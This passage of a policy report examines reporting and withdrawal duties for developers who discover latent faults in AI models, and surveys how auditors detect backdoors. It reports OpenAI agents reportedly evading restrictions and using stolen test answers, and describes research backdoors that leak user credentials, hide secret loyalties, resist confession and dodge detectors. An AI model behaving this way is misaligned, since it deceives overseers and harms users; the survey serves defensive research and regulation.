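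Better procedure could meet much of the objection. The government should publish in advance what kinds of finding can lead to withdrawal. When it acts, it should give the developer the test results, the conditions in which the fault appears, and the standard for a repair. Officials may have to keep a trigger out of the public version so that attackers cannot use it. The ten working days in European law are a reasonable period for the developer to reply. In an emergency, the regulator could block the model first and hear the developer within a few days.

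Others should be able to check the evidence. For the coding assistant, an independent team should repeat the hospital tests and compare the results with the code that hospitals would otherwise use. A 20% chance that the finding is right may justify a short block on hospital requests, as in the earlier calculation, but the regulator should have to show that the danger is more likely than not before keeping the whole product off the market for months. The order should also be as narrow as possible, so that banks can keep using a tool that works well for them.

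The regulator should have to justify the order before an independent court or tribunal. In England, a private party who obtains a temporary injunction normally promises to compensate the other side if the court later decides that it should not have granted the injunction. Governments could accept a similar duty when they withdraw a model on evidence that turns out to be wrong. The prospect of paying compensation would give officials a reason to check the evidence, though it might also make them too hesitant to act on the worst dangers.

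The hardest part is deciding when a withdrawal should end. Ashworth recalled the British sentence of Imprisonment for Public Protection, under which many offenders stayed in prison for far longer than their crimes deserved. If a withdrawal lasted until the developer proved the model safe, it might never end, because no set of tests can rule out every trigger. The order should therefore lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the regulator produces fresh evidence that the fault remains. A dangerous model could then return because the regulator ran out of time. For the coding assistant, a sensible compromise would be to renew the block only for hospitals and release the model to other customers.

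Breaking the order should be a crime only for people who knew about it and deliberately disobeyed it, and prosecutors should have to prove both beyond reasonable doubt. The engineer with the old copy would then be safe, while an executive who secretly kept selling the assistant to hospitals would face a proper criminal trial for something she had done.

Even a fair procedure is useless if the regulator never learns about the fault. The coding assistant's developer can read the audit, tell nobody and carry on with the release. The regulator's power to withdraw the model gives the developer no reason to report it.

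## The case for punishing silence and inaction, not discovery

Suppose the law required the coding assistant's developer to tell a regulator about the audit within a few days. The developer would commit an offence by hiding the fault, not by having a faulty model. Under this fourth position, finding a problem creates duties to report it, repair it, or withhold the model until it is safe. The state punishes only developers who neglect those duties.

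Punishing silence and inaction avoids some difficulties with the other positions. Developers cannot fully control what dispositions their training data produces or whether a hacker exploits them, but they can control whether they send a report. A prosecutor would only have to show that the company had the audit on Monday and that the regulator had heard nothing by the deadline, without estimating any patient's chance of dying.

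The penalty for concealing a fault has to be large enough to make reporting it worthwhile. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, including delay and repairs, *d* the chance that concealment is discovered, and *F* the penalty for concealment. A company that cares only about money, and expects no other loss from exposure, will report if *c* < *d* × *F*. If reporting the hospital fault would cost $10 million and the chance of exposure were one in five (both figures are invented), the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. A penalty for the fault itself would add to *c* and make concealment more tempting.

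### The dehumidifier case

American consumer law has imposed a duty of this kind since 1972. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

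The rules also give a company five working days to pass information from an employee who can appreciate its significance to the person responsible for reporting. After that, the company is treated as knowing it, even if the information never reached that person. A similar rule for AI would make it hard for a developer to argue that the auditors had never told its managers about the 40%.

A company can be required to report a product even if nobody has been hurt, and it can do so while denying that the product is defective. Knowingly failing to report can lead to civil penalties of up to $120,000 per violation, capped at $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Wilfully failing to report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and individual executives can be charged.

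Prosecutors rarely use the criminal provision. The main example concerns Gree, a Chinese manufacturer whose dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. According to prosecutors, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, who ran its American distributor, knew about the danger for at least six months before anyone told the Commission. In 2021 the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the government, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They were the first individuals convicted of this reporting offence, and a judge later sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

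The case shows that a reporting duty can be used to hold the people who made the decision responsible, which prosecutors failed to do after the deaths involving Ford and Uber cars. But customers had already reported fires, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would treat executives who had concealed only a laboratory result. Section 15(b) also would not cover the coding assistant, because software sold to hospitals is not a consumer product.

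### Known flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, relies more on requiring manufacturers to repair products or withhold them from sale. From 11 December 2027, any products manufacturers place on the market will have to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning those an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. They will also have to fix, without delay, vulnerabilities they discover later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

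The duty to report is narrower and has applied since 11 September 2026. It starts when a manufacturer learns that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also fix a flaw that no attacker has used, but reporting it to the authorities is voluntary.

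This difference from American consumer law makes sense because a government list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to spies and criminals. While the EU was negotiating the Act, a group of security experts objected even to the 24-hour warning for this reason. A report that a certain phrase makes an AI model help with weapons is likewise dangerous until the developer has repaired the model, so the developer may need to tell a regulator that such a phrase exists without revealing the phrase.

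Lawyers could disagree about whether the Act covers the coding assistant's fault. The exploitable flaws would be in the hospital's software, not in the assistant. A company that used the assistant to write a booking system could not lawfully sell that system if it knew of such a flaw. The assistant's developer could argue that a tendency to write bad code is a defect of quality, not a vulnerability that anyone can exploit. That argument would be much weaker if the model contained a backdoor activated by a password.

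### Protecting people who report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976 to collect near misses like that one. NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. In return for a report, the FAA promises not to fine the person or suspend their licence for a violation, on several conditions:

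- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and record that a violation took place. The promise covers only the sanction.

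The scheme protects individuals, so it is a better model for an engineer who admits letting bad data into a training run than for the engineer's employer. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies. A company can usually avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting fix. Those conditions would protect a developer that reported and fixed the hospital fault in the coding assistant, but not one that reported the fault and sold the assistant without fixing it.

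Most proposals for safe harbours in AI would protect outside researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that exposes dangerous behaviour, so in 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed standard flaw reports and a central body to pass them on, since a flaw in one company's model often affects others. These measures would help an outside researcher who discovered the hospital fault, but they don't specify what the developer should do with the report.

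The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers some immunity from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. The immunity would not cover recklessness, and to keep it, developers would have to publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. A developer that disclosed a failure too late could therefore lose its immunity, but the loss would matter only if somebody was harmed and sued.

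### California: an exception for evaluations

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025).

The California Legislature's law *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines four kinds of incident, three of which require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

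The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception for evaluations excludes most audit findings from incident reporting. If auditors test whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and it does, the developer need not report this as an incident. The developer might have to report the same behavior if it happened while the model was fixing a customer's software. The exception has a sensible purpose, since researchers routinely provoke deception in test models and a report on each experiment would be useless. But deliberate tests are also the most likely way to discover a latent disposition before it does any damage. A finding from interpretability research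 is even less likely to count as an incident, because a model can contain the internal mechanisms for deception without having deceived anyone.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators narrowed the law to meet objections by restricting some incident categories to cases of actual harm, dropping mandatory independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

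Findings can still reach the state by other routes. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

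All of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The hospital assistant does none of these things. It only writes bad code that somebody else attacks, so the fault would not be a catastrophic risk under the law even if 100 patients might die.

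Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but only large developers face the civil penalty, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the $50 million needed in the earlier example.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover an outside auditor. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act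 (TFAIA)*. Anyone may use it to warn the state about a model, but the hospital fault would not count as a critical safety incident.

### New York: three days from a reasonable belief

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines critical safety incidents in the same four ways, with the same exception for evaluations.

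New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer concludes that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. A developer therefore gains less in New York by postponing a formal conclusion, because the 72 hours can start before its staff agree on what happened.

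Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm adds that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write detailed rules, which California's agency lacks. The department could use that power to clarify what developers must report, but it could hardly remove the injury requirement from a statutory definition. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, as IRMI notes. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, and that large developers can already register.

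### The EU: a report before release

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, so finding a dangerous disposition does not qualify by itself.

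The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to a duty that starts with discovery. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory should send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks, including test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, it should not release the model. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, it should update the report. An audit that revealed a hidden tendency to help with biological weapons would undermine the claim that the risks were acceptable, even if nobody had typed the trigger.

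OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

Whether the hospital fault counts as a systemic risk is debatable. The definition covers foreseeable negative effects on public health or safety that can spread at scale, and a popular coding assistant could spread the same weakness to hundreds of hospitals. But the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and a model doesn't need advanced capabilities to write bad code.

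### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

Five days after Hugging Face revealed the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that state law had "arguably" not required this disclosure. They considered California's law, New York's, which was not yet in force, and Illinois's SB 315, which uses the same definition of an incident.

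Nobody was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three kinds of incident that require harm did not apply. The only remaining kind was deception. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving the developer. But they may have just used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

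The exception for evaluations probably did not protect OpenAI, because it had not designed its test to elicit an attack on a real company. The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubted that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries did so.

They see a deeper problem in the order of events. An agency usually needs details about an incident to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has grown, but under the state laws, someone has to settle those questions before the duty to report begins. If a report is due, it needs to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

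Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures could all qualify. The two authors would also include model theft and loss of control even where nobody was harmed, and pay more attention to models that companies use in-house. This would cover many latent dispositions, but the standard is vaguer than the one they criticise, which is partly why they want an agency to have the power to refine it.

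### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four other sponsors on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it was referred to committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the states' four kinds of incident but removes the requirement of injury from two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control of such model". Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The escape of OpenAI's agents would very likely have been reportable as a loss of control.

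The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued. In the earlier example, where the penalty had to exceed $50 million, concealment would become unprofitable after 50 days if courts imposed the maximum.

Under the bill, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. To meet the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. Because this duty would fall on the verifier, the finding would be reported whether or not the developer wanted it to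 be.

The Secretary could suspend development, release or in-house use of the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The bill would therefore let the government restrain a model and punish those who resist, but only for the gravest dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, remarks that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

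The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. That would be a good trade for anyone who wants earlier reporting, provided that Congress keeps the broader definition. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

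A second federal bill is closer to a pure reporting duty. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. That would include failed attempts, which reveal a disposition without causing harm.

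### The coding assistant's four choices

The table shows what a large developer must tell California about two findings. One is the hospital fault, which arose by accident. The other, serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk, is a hidden tendency to give expert help with a biological weapon when a user types a certain phrase. Auditors discovered both in deliberate tests, and neither has harmed anyone.

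| Developer's choice | Hospital fault | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the model, then releases it | Nothing | A summary of the risk assessment and its results, published at release |
| Shelves it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uses it in-house | Nothing | A confidential summary, if the developer has assessed the risk from in-house use |
| Releases it unrepaired | Nothing, unless its own framework promises otherwise | The same published summary as after a repair; leaving out the result would break the law |

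From January, the outcomes under New York's law will be nearly the same. The silent release of the coding assistant violates no duty under either state's AI law, even though it looked like the clearest case for punishment. California's general consumer law might still apply if the developer had advertised the assistant as safe for hospitals.

The bottom right-hand cell of the table is worrying in another way, because a developer that honestly publishes the result can still release the dangerous model if its own framework allows that. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 says that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Public anger might deter the developer, and a court could later treat the release as negligent, but the law itself punishes silence and mostly doesn't punish inaction. The EU's code is better because it calls on developers to withhold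 models with unacceptable risks.

The gap for in-house use has a different cause. In the two states, the quarterly summary covers whatever assessments a company has made, but the laws set no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess less, or not at all. Companies must also follow a published framework that describes how they handle risks from in-house use, but this is only a partial remedy because they write the framework themselves. In Europe, the model report is due when a model goes on the market. The Act's introductory recitals exempt models that companies use purely for internal processes, but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is unclear what that requires for a model that never reaches a customer.

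The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by extending verification to in-house use for the largest companies. But whether a developer had to report the hospital fault would depend on its cause. A fault planted by a rogue engineer would probably count as an unauthorised modification of the model's weights, which the developer would have to report, but one that came from old hospital code in the training data would not need reporting. The auditors in the example cannot tell which cause is the right one, so the developer might not know whether the 72-hour reporting period had begun.

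A rule modelled on section 15(b) would avoid that problem because it would apply whatever the cause of the danger. The developer would have ten working days to check the 40% figure and a day to report it. A second rule, modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act, would stop the developer from selling the assistant to hospitals until it had repaired the fault or blocked their requests. Shelving the model would satisfy the second rule, but the developer should probably still send a short report, since other companies may have trained on the same data. The rules would need to treat in-house use like a sale wherever the code ends up in software that hospitals run.

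### Vague triggers, too many reports and too little knowledge

Companies can fairly object to a fine of $1 million a day for failing to recognise something that the law does not define. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that copies itself onto another company's servers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the discouraging precedent of Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

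But section 15(b) has used the phrase "substantial product hazard" for half a century. The phrase has survived because the Commission's rules explain which factors matter, such as the number of defective products and the severity of possible injury, and because a company can report without admitting anything. AI rules should likewise make the first report easy to make and free of legal consequences, and reserve large penalties for companies that clearly understood what they had found. A numerical threshold would help in some cases. A regulator could require a report whenever a coding model's rate of exploitable flaws rises tenfold for an identifiable group of customers, which would cover the hospital fault but not the effect that CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1.

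A broad duty could also produce more reports than anyone can read. Automated audits can run thousands of tests on each new version of a model, and cautious lawyers would send the government every odd result. But NASA's aviation reporting system has received around 100,000 reports in a busy year, and its analysts screen them for urgent hazards, which suggests that volume alone would not make the duty unworkable. There are also few frontier developers. An agency with a few competent engineers could read a report on each of the roughly 80 escapes that California attributes to OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most incidents and rapid ones only for the most severe, which would reduce the burden further.

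Information also has to reach someone who can use it, and a state emergency office may have no one who can judge whether a backdoor is real. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing reports widely would bring in more expertise, but it would also give more people access to details that attackers want.

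The most serious weakness of a duty triggered by knowledge is that it does not bind a developer that knows nothing. A company that never tests its assistant on hospital software has no finding to report. American consumer law reduces the advantage of not testing by treating companies as knowing what they would have learned with due care, and New York's "reasonable belief" standard has a similar effect. Neither helps much with a hidden trigger, because a careful company could easily miss it. Legislators would also have to require testing, as Article 55 does. They would then have to decide how much testing is enough, and in 2024 Anthropic thought California was not ready to write that kind of technical rule.

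## How far a finding can be trusted

So far, this report has assumed that the coding assistant's auditors were right about the 40%. Real auditors sometimes raise false alarms about sound models, which could make an innocent developer lose its product, and sometimes miss dangerous models, which leaves a regulator with nothing to act on. How often they make each mistake depends on the kind of evidence they use and how much they know before they start.

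| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | A way to send prompts, some of which come close to the trigger | The model misbehaved under those conditions |
| Probe on internal activity | The numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt, and usually a guess about the kind of misbehaviour | On this prompt, the model's internal state resembles its state when it misbehaves |
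| Recovered trigger | The model's weights | A particular phrase changes the model's behaviour |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model | Fine-tuning made certain words or topics more prominent |

### Behavioural tests

A judge can follow a behavioural test easily, because the auditors ask the model to do something and record what it does. The hard part is choosing what to ask. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built software agents that secretly uploaded the user's login credentials on at least 99.6% of requests once the system date reached 2026. Four standard benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish these agents from harmless ones trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half, and the backdoored agents scored better on one of the four.

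The team had more success when it raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. At the highest temperature, the upload appeared on 2% to 4% of requests that did not contain the trigger, whereas the harmless agents never produced it in 12,000 trials. But the team recognised the upload by searching for its exact text, and an auditor who didn't know that text would need another way to spot it.

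Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how often an AI agent could find hidden behaviours in other models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

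No single tool was best for everything. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. But they helped the agent identify models that deferred too much to users, raising its successes on those models from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs. An audit that uses one tool can therefore miss faults that a generally weaker tool would find.

Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. That error rate is important for deciding liability. Even in a successful run, nine of the agent's ten guesses could be wrong. Engineers can use the guesses to decide where to look next, but a regulator should not treat each one as a finding.

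Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a more specific danger by training open models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician. In conversations that fit this description, the models did so about 70% of the time. The researchers then tried five fixed questioning techniques. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user brought it out. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques revealed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model.

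When the auditor knew everything, the problem was false alarms. Loyal-looking behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three models trained to be loyal, but also in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before that training. Petri held only 20 conversations with each model, so these figures are rough. Still, an auditor who tested only a trained model might have reported a finding based on behaviour that an ordinary model also shows.

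An auditor's access to a model can matter as much as the auditor's technique. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. Lamerton and Roger note that asking that model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Outside auditors who test a commercial model through its public interface usually have no more access than the fourth team did.

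### Probes on a model's internal activity

As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for something the auditor cares about, such as whether the model is about to misbehave.

The best-known probe came soon after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues described backdoored models that kept their behaviour through safety training. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues built the probe without using the backdoor's trigger. They compared a model's activations for opposite answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one random prompt on which the model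 was about to misbehave and one on which it was not, a probe would score the first higher more than 99 times in 100.

The result is impressive, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is already in the prompt. It could be used to stop a deployed model just before it did something harmful, but an auditor could not use it to detect a dangerous disposition in a model that was behaving well, unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. According to the same source, the signal may not appear in other families of models, or in a backdoor designed with the probe in mind.

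Kumar's small model wrote unsafe database code when the year was 2024, and Kumar looked for a single internal feature that marked this trigger. The best feature had no false positives but flagged only 25% of the prompts with the trigger. That was the highest rate possible, because 500 prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active on only 125 prompts, the top 5% of 2,500. The lack of false positives is less impressive than it sounds, because Kumar selected the feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a real auditor would not have those labels. A rival method found almost nothing in the same model.

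A feature that detects the trigger may also contribute little to the misbehaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

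In the coding assistant, a feature that activated whenever a prompt mentioned a hospital might show only that the model can recognise hospitals, as any good model should. To connect it with the unsafe code, researchers would have to suppress the feature and check whether the model produced the flaws less often.

### Recovering the trigger

Models memorise some of their training examples, which can include the poisoned ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used this to build a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. It gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to them. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write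 insecure code.

The scanner works mainly on fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context, such as any request about a hospital. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned text. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on one of their own backdoored models, only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

A recovered trigger is persuasive evidence because anyone with access to the model can type it in and see what happens. It is less useful for showing who planted the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the same harmful behaviour. The phrase auditors recover may therefore differ from the planted one, and an engineer should not be suspected just because a similar phrase appears in her notes. Odd phrases that nobody planted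 can also get harmful answers from many ordinary models, so auditors should try a phrase on comparable models before calling it a backdoor.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning introduced a dangerous disposition, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning may reveal it. The developer has both versions. An outsider may also have both if the model is a modified copy of a public one, but not if it is a closed commercial product.

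*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors in a small open model. Each method ranked the words that fine-tuning had made more prominent. One backdoor made the model work whales into its answers when triggered. For that backdoor, the best method, which compared the weights, ranked "whale" first, and the rest of its list was mostly fragments and common words like "the" and "for". In 11 of 12 settings, this method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600 candidates.

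The researchers knew in advance which word they hoped to see. An auditor reading the same list would have to recognise the word's importance without that knowledge, which is easy when the word is as out of place as "whale" but harder when the sign of danger is a shift in words like "sorry" and "illegal".

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls exposed two false detections. For one backdoor, words of refusal ranked as high in the control as in the dangerous model. A method that searched for triggers also ranked the trigger just as high in a model where it did nothing. An auditor who compared the dangerous model only with the original would have counted both results as successes.

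Every method failed in at least one case. Comparing the outputs of the two model versions ranked a whale word first for the ordinary whale backdoor, but 8,582nd for a whale backdoor designed to escape detection. Comparing the weights still found the disguised whale backdoor, but missed other disguised backdoors.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights and found that their backdoored agents had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original model as the harmless ones. To make this comparison, an auditor has to train a harmless counterpart with the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misdescribe.

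Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not need the earlier version. They trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then ranked topics as suspicious by looking for other prompts on which the imitation failed. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant topics come first, the ranking scored about 0.63 for the model whose political leaning changed for users with federal ties, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking is useful for guiding further testing, but it does not establish whether the model is dangerous. It also helps only if the auditor's prompts include something close to the trigger.

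### Dispositions that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers gave models hidden behaviours on purpose, since they could not otherwise know what there was to find or count what they missed. The results may not carry over to a disposition that arose by accident.

An accidental disposition should be easier to detect in some ways, because nobody has tried to conceal it, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning. But a scanner that looks for memorised poisoned training data may find none, and if the disposition arose during the main training, there may be no clean earlier version to compare the model with. The effect may also be weaker. Planted behaviours in these experiments typically appeared in 70% to 100% of the intended cases, while the Tibetan detail in CrowdStrike's tests added only about eight percentage points to the rate of vulnerable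 code.

*AuditBench* tested models that had learned the same 14 behaviours either from documents describing them or from example conversations. On the models taught from documents, the agent with the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The tool helped much less on the models taught from conversations, and it gave almost no advantage over ordinary chat on those with the strongest training against confession. Since the teaching method made so much difference, a published detection rate may not apply to a fault that arose in an entirely different way.

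Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method on behaviour they had not planted, including political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. One version of their score ranked the relevant topics fairly well, at 0.54, while another reached 0.30. A random order would have scored 0.16. The method detected a real signal, but an auditor would have had to choose between the two versions without knowing which topics were relevant.

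The evidence is therefore strongest for planted backdoors, where somebody has clearly done wrong, and weakest for accidental faults, where a developer's guilt depends on what it knew. A developer accused of ignoring an accidental fault could fairly ask how well the auditor's method performs on such faults, which in most cases nobody has measured.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 10 of which have a dangerous disposition. The test detects 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 5% of the sound ones (all figures are invented). It therefore flags 9 dangerous models and about 50 sound ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag is right about 15% of the time.

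The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is *rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*], where *r* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *f* is the share of safe models that it flags. A lawyer who told a jury that the test was "90% accurate" would be describing *s*, not the chance that a flagged model is dangerous.

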